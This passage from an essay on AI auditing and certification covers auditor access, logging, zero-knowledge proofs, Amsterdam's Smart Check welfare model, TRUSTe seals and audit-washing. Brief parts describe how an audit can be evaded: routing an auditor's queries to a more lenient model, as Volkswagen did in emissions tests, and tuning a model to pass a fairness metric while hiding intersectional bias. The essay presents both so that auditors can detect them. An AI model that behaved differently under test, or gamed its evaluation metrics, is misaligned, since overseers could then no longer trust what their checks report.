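The judges also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices. But they left the conditions under which a patient can claim damages from a careless body to national law, so the threat of a lawsuit may be a stronger incentive in some countries than in others.

The EU has since replaced the directive with a regulation that requires unannounced audits of manufacturers of riskier devices. The AI Act is closer to the old directive in this respect. It requires periodic audits, during which the notified body "may" carry out additional tests. Suppose a provider of emotion recognition software states in its technical documentation that it trained the model on licensed images of 12,000 volunteers, but its payment records show fees for only 3,000. A notified body that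 read only the technical documentation would have no reason to doubt the larger figure.

### What can an auditor conclude from the evidence she gets?

An auditor's access limits which criteria she can use. The table shows how this would work for the loan model.

| What she can examine | A criterion it can support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The lender assessed the model's risks before launch | The assessment contains false figures |
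| The model's answers to her queries | Changing only an applicant's sex rarely changes the decision | She never submits the kind of application that causes a problem |
| Training data and decision records | Approval rates for real applicants differ by at most five points | The lender left out some records |
| Code and internal parameters | The model does not use nationality as an input | Another input stands in for nationality |

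Query access lets an auditor test a model's behaviour without seeing how it works. If she submits 400 randomly chosen pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and the model gives both applications in every pair the same decision, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that sex changes the decision in fewer than about 0.75 per cent of such pairs.

Testing a random sample of applications is a poor way to find rare problems. If the model automatically refuses graduates of foreign universities who live in one postcode, and one application in 10,000 fits that description, a sample of 400 has only a 4 per cent chance of including one. An auditor who could read the rules of a simple decision tree would find the problem at once. In a large neural network, even full access to the parameters might not reveal it, because the rule is not written out anywhere.

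An auditor also needs to know that she is testing the model that customers get. Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and a lender could similarly send an auditor's queries to a more generous model. To guard against this, she can apply through ordinary customer accounts, or resubmit old applications and compare the answers with the decisions the lender sent to customers.

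Companies often have legitimate reasons to restrict an auditor's access, such as trade secrets and applicants' privacy. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a client has to tell its certifier before the audit if it will withhold records, source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without them. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead. The certifier is the right party to make this decision, but if it insists on seeing the data, it may lose the client to a certifier that doesn't.

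### Logs have to exist before the audit

An auditor can negotiate for access to records only if someone kept them. To check the loan model's fairness over a year, she needs the model version, input, output and any human override for every decision, as well as group data that the lender may lawfully keep. The lender's model update in March stopped the recording of the model version, and no later audit could fully make up for that loss.

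Developers seldom log the information such an audit needs, according to Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*. They searched 85 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for calls to 20 software libraries that deal with privacy, fairness, explanation or security. Of the 5,733 calls they found, 89.3 per cent concerned privacy and 2.1 per cent fairness. The projects commonly logged performance, but not measures of fairness, the strength of privacy protection or the influence of each input on a decision.

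The sample included only projects that showed some concern for responsible AI, so other public projects may well log even less. But code on GitHub may not be typical of regulated lenders, which have legal reasons to keep records. Foalem and colleagues also proposed a list of measures to log and asked practitioners about it. Only 22 people responded, 0.8 per cent of those invited, so their support is weak evidence that the list would work in practice.

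### Proving a result without revealing the model

Cryptography may let a lender prove the result of a test while keeping its model secret. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, propose a framework for audits based on zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement has the form

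*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *C* is a computation, *x* is public information, *w* is secret information and *y* is the public result.

The lender would first publish digital fingerprints of the loan model and the test data. Anyone can use these to detect later changes, but not to reconstruct the originals. The lender would then agree with the auditor on a test, such as whether approval rates for creditworthy applicants differ by at most five percentage points. In the formula, *x* contains the fingerprints and the limit, *w* contains the model and the data, and *y* is "pass". The computation *C* checks that the secret files match the fingerprints, runs the model and compares the gap with the limit. The lender's software converts this computation into additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for steps that do not fit that form, and produces a proof that the auditor can check herself.

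Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their framework with two proof systems, on models for tabular data and on a compact image model, MobileNet-v2. The framework itself added a small, stable overhead. Producing the proofs still takes a lot of computation, so they recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits. For a constant stream of decisions, proving a random sample takes less computation.

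A proof that anyone can check would remove some of the auditor's influence over the result. A lender would gain nothing by looking for an auditor who will overlook a mistake in the arithmetic, but it could still look for one who will agree to an easy test.

The proof also cannot show that the lender supplied honest test data. If the lender left out its branch applications, it could produce a valid proof of a four-point gap when the real gap was seven. The proof cannot establish that five points is an acceptable limit, or that loan officers have time to override a refusal. It does not show that customers get the tested model, unless the lender also proves that the model with the published fingerprint made their decisions. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore treat the proofs as evidence and leave the judgment about compliance to the auditor.

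An auditor can make a lender's data harder to manipulate by having the lender publish a cryptographic hash of its decision log every evening. When she picks the dates to test months later, the lender can no longer change the entries without her noticing. The lender could still have left a decision out of the log before publishing the hash, so she also compares the number of entries with the number of answers its mailing system sent to applicants.

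## Does a finding of compliance show that a system is safe?

Even a skilled and independent auditor with full access can pass a model that goes on to harm people. Assume from here on that her finding is true. A customer, a minister or a rejected applicant will often want to conclude more from it:

*The system met criteria* C *at time* T *on evidence* E. *Therefore it is acceptably safe.*

"Acceptably safe" means that the remaining risk of serious harm is low enough to tolerate. The conclusion needs five further premises:

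1. *C* covers all the serious harms that the system could cause.
2. The thresholds in *C* are strict enough.
3. The measures in *C* track the harm itself.
4. *E* represents the conditions in which people use the system.
5. Nothing important has changed since *T*.

A compliance audit normally tests none of these five premises. If an auditor were 90 per cent confident in each, and they were independent, she could be only 59 per cent confident that all five held.

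### A harm off the list and a limit nobody set

TRUSTe, an American certifier, sold privacy seals for websites to display. In January 2006 its list of certified members included the site of Direct Revenue, whose advertising software tracked people's browsing and was known for installing itself without their consent. When people tried to remove the software, it reinstalled itself, in some cases disguised as a printer driver. The seal's rules did not restrict the software that a site offered, as Edelman (2009) notes in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, so the company's worst conduct fell outside the criteria.

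Another certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who signed up for a series of deals. TRUSTe required sites to disclose how they used personal information, but it didn't limit how much email people could receive as a result. Maxmoolah's privacy policy allowed it to pass on addresses, and one test address received 485 emails a week. The criteria did address the use of personal data, but they set the threshold so low that disclosure was enough. AI standards that let a company choose its own tolerance for bias carry the same risk.

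### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators could demand flagged applicants' bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a higher share of cases and avoid bias.

The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of algorithms, lists assessments of data protection and human rights, and names the Netherlands Court of Audit's framework as a source. The city chose a type of model with explainable predictions and left out gender, nationality and age. Its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte gave their approval, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation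 by three news organisations. Nobody issued a certificate, but few public bodies have done more to meet the usual criteria before launch.

One of the three, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, analysed the model's results by group. The table shows four measures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
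| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30 per cent worse. But an applicant whose form is in order cares about how likely such applicants are to be wrongly investigated, and that risk was 70 per cent higher for non-Dutch applicants.

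Equalising the city's measure would not have closed this gap. The figures imply that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants in the data needed no investigation, against 40 per cent of the others. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged about 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26 per cent of the Dutch applicants who needed none. These percentages depend on caseworkers' judgments about who needed investigation, which the city admitted were subjective.

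To correct the bias, the city gave less weight in training to faulty past applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more weight to their sound ones. The new version wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it also seemed better than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed a closer look.

Then, in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 incoming applications through the model. According to Lighthouse's analysis, it was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The original version had been biased against men and non-Dutch applicants. The pilot also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem hardly improved.

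Part of the explanation is that the earlier evidence did not represent the conditions in which the model was used. The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and caseworkers had judged more than half of them worth investigating. In ordinary work they flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Such a difference can make a model that looks good in testing perform badly in use. For example, a model might flag 70 per cent of faulty applications and 25 per cent of sound ones. If half of the applications are faulty, 26 per cent of its flags are wrong. If 7 per cent are faulty, 83 per cent of the same model's flags are wrong.

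Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold for flagging would have fixed the excess investigations, but it has no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias. Chance may have contributed to the bias. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the men, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. The city reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because Lighthouse published its code and the underlying results, while the city's page gives no figures. But privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the newsroom sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned the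 totals. The officials could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. In both accounts, the deciding point was that the city could not rule out discrimination.

The list of groups was also incomplete. Lighthouse found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that the correction for nationality had made this worse. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

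The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's interview *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. Smart Check partly supports this claim. Tests before the pilot revealed the bias against migrants, but only live applications showed how the corrected model behaved.

### Parts that pass separately

Suppose a lender uses software that extracts monthly income from payslips and feeds it to a scoring model built for yearly income. Each component passes its own tests, but together they treat an applicant who earns €36,000 a year as if she earned €3,000.

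In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for audits that would catch such faults. They searched six databases in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that dealt with how the parts of an AI system work together. Those audits examined connections between components, as with the payslips; between a system and its surroundings, such as the loan officers who act on its scores; and between several AI systems, as when a chatbot's summary feeds into a risk model.

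The field is immature. About two-thirds of the documents proposed a method or concept instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification. Only 10.3 per cent assessed whether parts were compatible, and only 6.9 per cent assessed whether somebody had clear authority over the system's decisions. Some authors treated a test of the model as a test of the system. For example, one audit of systems for recognising melanoma measured only how well the models classified images.

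These percentages describe the research literature. Davis and colleagues left out ISO and IEEE standards, and the databases they searched hold few of the audits that companies commission privately. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers have no settled method for auditing whole systems, but weak evidence about how often companies audit them.

Davis and colleagues' main example of failure comes from aviation, where integration audits are compulsory. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to the incident analyses they cite, Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software and put it into service without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in how to counter its errors. Two of the premises fail in this case. Approval of the earlier design was not evidence about the later one, and no test of the software alone could show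 what an untrained pilot would do when it malfunctioned. Aviation's mature system of integration audits did not prevent the crashes, which is also a reason not to expect too much from such audits.

### Are certified organisations safer?

If compliance were a good sign of safety, certified organisations should cause less harm than others. Edelman tested this on about half a million popular websites. SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on, had examined the sites automatically. It entered a different email address in each web form to see which forms led to junk mail, and installed the programs it found on virtual computers to check for spyware. The table compares the holders of two privacy seals with the other sites.

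| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should reassure a visitor only if

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy),

that is, if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test. About 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had it, and 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity, and when he compared only sites with web forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

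BBBOnLine was stricter. It required applicants to join a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better than other sites, but the difference could be luck, because only three members were untrustworthy when seven were expected. The careful checks also created a backlog, and the programme later closed to new applicants.

TRUSTe had already disputed an earlier version of the study in a reply on its blog (TRUSTe, 2006). It wrote that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor tended towards distrust and was no authority on privacy. The last point is fair, because SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules mainly covered privacy policies. Some of the 50 sites may therefore have met every criterion, which makes the result worse for visitors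 who took the seal as a general sign of safety.

TRUSTe's claim that it improved its members is compatible with Edelman's figures. Suppose 10.8 per cent of the sites that apply for a seal are untrustworthy, because dubious companies have the most to gain from looking honest. If certification reforms half of them, 5.4 per cent of members are still untrustworthy, which is twice the rate among other sites. This is a selection effect, meaning that the groups differed before certification.

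Selection can also make certification look more effective than it is. If only careful lenders apply for a certificate, certified lenders will have fewer complaints even if the audit changes nothing. The certificate can still help customers choose a lender, but the difference in complaints is not evidence that making certification compulsory would reduce them, because careless lenders would then get the certificate too.

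To measure improvement, researchers have to compare organisations that were similar at the start. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with similar ones that did not. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, workforce and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

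The standard's purpose is reliable quality, so the business benefits were unsurprisingly larger than the safety benefits. Fewer injuries at the same total cost could mean that adopters prevented mainly minor accidents, or that costs vary too much to show a small improvement. Matching also cannot remove every difference between adopters and other companies. A company whose managers are planning to expand may adopt ISO 9001 to win new customers, and would have grown without it. Random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment, avoids this problem, but nobody has yet assigned AI certificates at random.

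ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001, so the California study suggests that it might improve how organisations are run, with at most a modest effect on harms that the standard does not directly limit.

### Audit-washing and gaming

A company can benefit when its system is found compliant but is not safe, because, as with greenwashing, it gets credit for work it has not done. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Goodman and Trehu, uses the term "audit-washing" for cases where an audit that is inadequate or lacks clear standards gives false assurance that a company obeys norms and laws.

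Goodman and Trehu give the example of an outside privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The assessment suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period several courts ruled against Google, and some of the rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessors had compared Google's programme with the company's own goals, so their verdict could be accurate and still give the public little information about whether Google respected people's privacy.

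They also discuss the civil rights audit that Facebook, now Meta, commissioned in 2018. The final report, two years later, was severely critical. The company promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them, and it was not obliged to adopt any. A company can thus gain some credit for openness even from an audit it fails. Better criteria alone would not solve this problem, because it comes from the lack of consequences for failing.

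Gaming is different, because the company changes its system, but only in ways that improve the measured result. Suppose a criterion compares approval rates for creditworthy applicants by sex and by ethnicity, and a lender tunes its model until both gaps disappear:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Minority | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Both groups | 85% | 85% | |

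If each cell has equal numbers, the model passes perfectly even though women in the majority and men in the minority are each ten points worse off than the others. Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam on its algorithms, warned the city that its correction for nationality could hide a similar problem for migrant women. Amsterdam did not intend to cheat, so its case shows that honest optimisation can produce the same result as gaming.

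Fair notice makes gaming easier, because a lender that knows the criterion in advance can work on passing the test as well as on preventing the harm it is meant to detect. Secret test cases make gaming harder, because a lender cannot tune its model to particular combinations of sex, ethnicity and age without knowing which ones the auditor will check.

### What an enforced minimum achieves

A compliance criterion can still reduce harm without guaranteeing safety, just as a speed limit prevents some deaths on a road that remains dangerous. To do so, the minimum it sets has to address a real harm, and somebody has to enforce it. The factories in Gujarat cut their pollution once auditors reported mostly true readings.

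Smart Check also supports this reply more strongly than it first appears to. The city had required that the model not discriminate. It measured the results on real applications, could not show that it had met the requirement, and stopped. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Rotterdam suspended the model only after outsiders investigated it.

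Amsterdam's preparations also left records that the city could disclose. Outsiders could use its code, its documentation and several versions of the model to trace where the bias had appeared. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* contrasts this with the newsroom's earlier investigations, in which agencies took months or years to release such material. It was also clear who had to answer for the project. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot to the city council in November 2023 and later explained his reasons there. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

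Stopping a system that fails its criteria does not always reduce harm. Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen applications, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city had held the model to a condition that it did not apply to its caseworkers. Because accounts of the pilot conflict, it is unclear whether residents are better off with caseworkers than they would have been with the model.

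A system may also break a rule without hurting anybody. The lender that failed to record its model version for eleven days in March was non-compliant, yet its decisions on those days may have been as good as on any others. An auditor should report the breach and keep that finding separate from her view of how dangerous it was.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Open-ended testing can find harms that the criteria omit. Davis and colleagues distinguish exploring risks, for instance by asking users open questions, from determining whether a known risk exceeds a limit. In their sample, 53.4 per cent of the documents described audits that produced numerical results and 34.5 per cent described pass-or-fail or similar verdicts, while only 17.2 per cent involved sets of questions. An auditor could spend a fifth of her time outside the checklist, asking welfare applicants what went wrong for them or breaking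 down the results by characteristics that the developer never tested. In Amsterdam, parenthood would have been an obvious characteristic to test. She should report such findings separately, and they can become criteria for the next audit.

Incident reports can serve the same purpose after launch, provided that they lead somebody to revise the criteria. If three lenders report that their models refused seasonal workers because of gaps in their income, the regulator could require every lender to test for this problem. It helps to decide in advance when a review is required, for example within 90 days of any serious incident involving a system that had passed its audit. Such incidents are especially informative, since each means that the audit was wrong or that one of the five premises failed. TRUSTe did something similar, though late, when it developed a separate certification for downloadable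 software after complaints about spyware, which its website rules had not covered.

An expiry date limits how long people can rely on old evidence, but only if the certificate lapses on that date. TRUSTe had promised to recertify its members every year. The FTC (2015) alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and approved a final order that forbids the company to misrepresent its certification process. It would be safer for the seal to disappear automatically unless the certifier renews it. A machine learning model can also change before its certificate expires. A lender that retrains its model every month would use a dozen versions during a one-year certificate, so the certificate should also lapse after a defined change, such as a new data source or a shift in approval rates of more than three percentage points.

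Finally, the verdict itself can name what the auditor did not examine. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, whose authors considered "understanding what we were not auditing" just as important as defining what they were. They had restricted themselves to one product because they lacked access to the company's other tools. For the lender, such a verdict might read:

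*From January to June, the model approved creditworthy men and women at rates that differed by three percentage points, within the lender's own limit of five. The auditor tested version 4.2 on applications from the website and the branches. She did not test for differences by parenthood or disability, examine the software that reads payslips, or check whether loan officers notice wrong refusals. This opinion lapses after twelve months, or earlier if the lender changes the model.*

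An auditor cannot list everything she did not check, and readers could easily ignore a long list. She should therefore name the serious harms already known in the field that she did not check for, and any unchecked parts of the system that a reader would assume she had checked.
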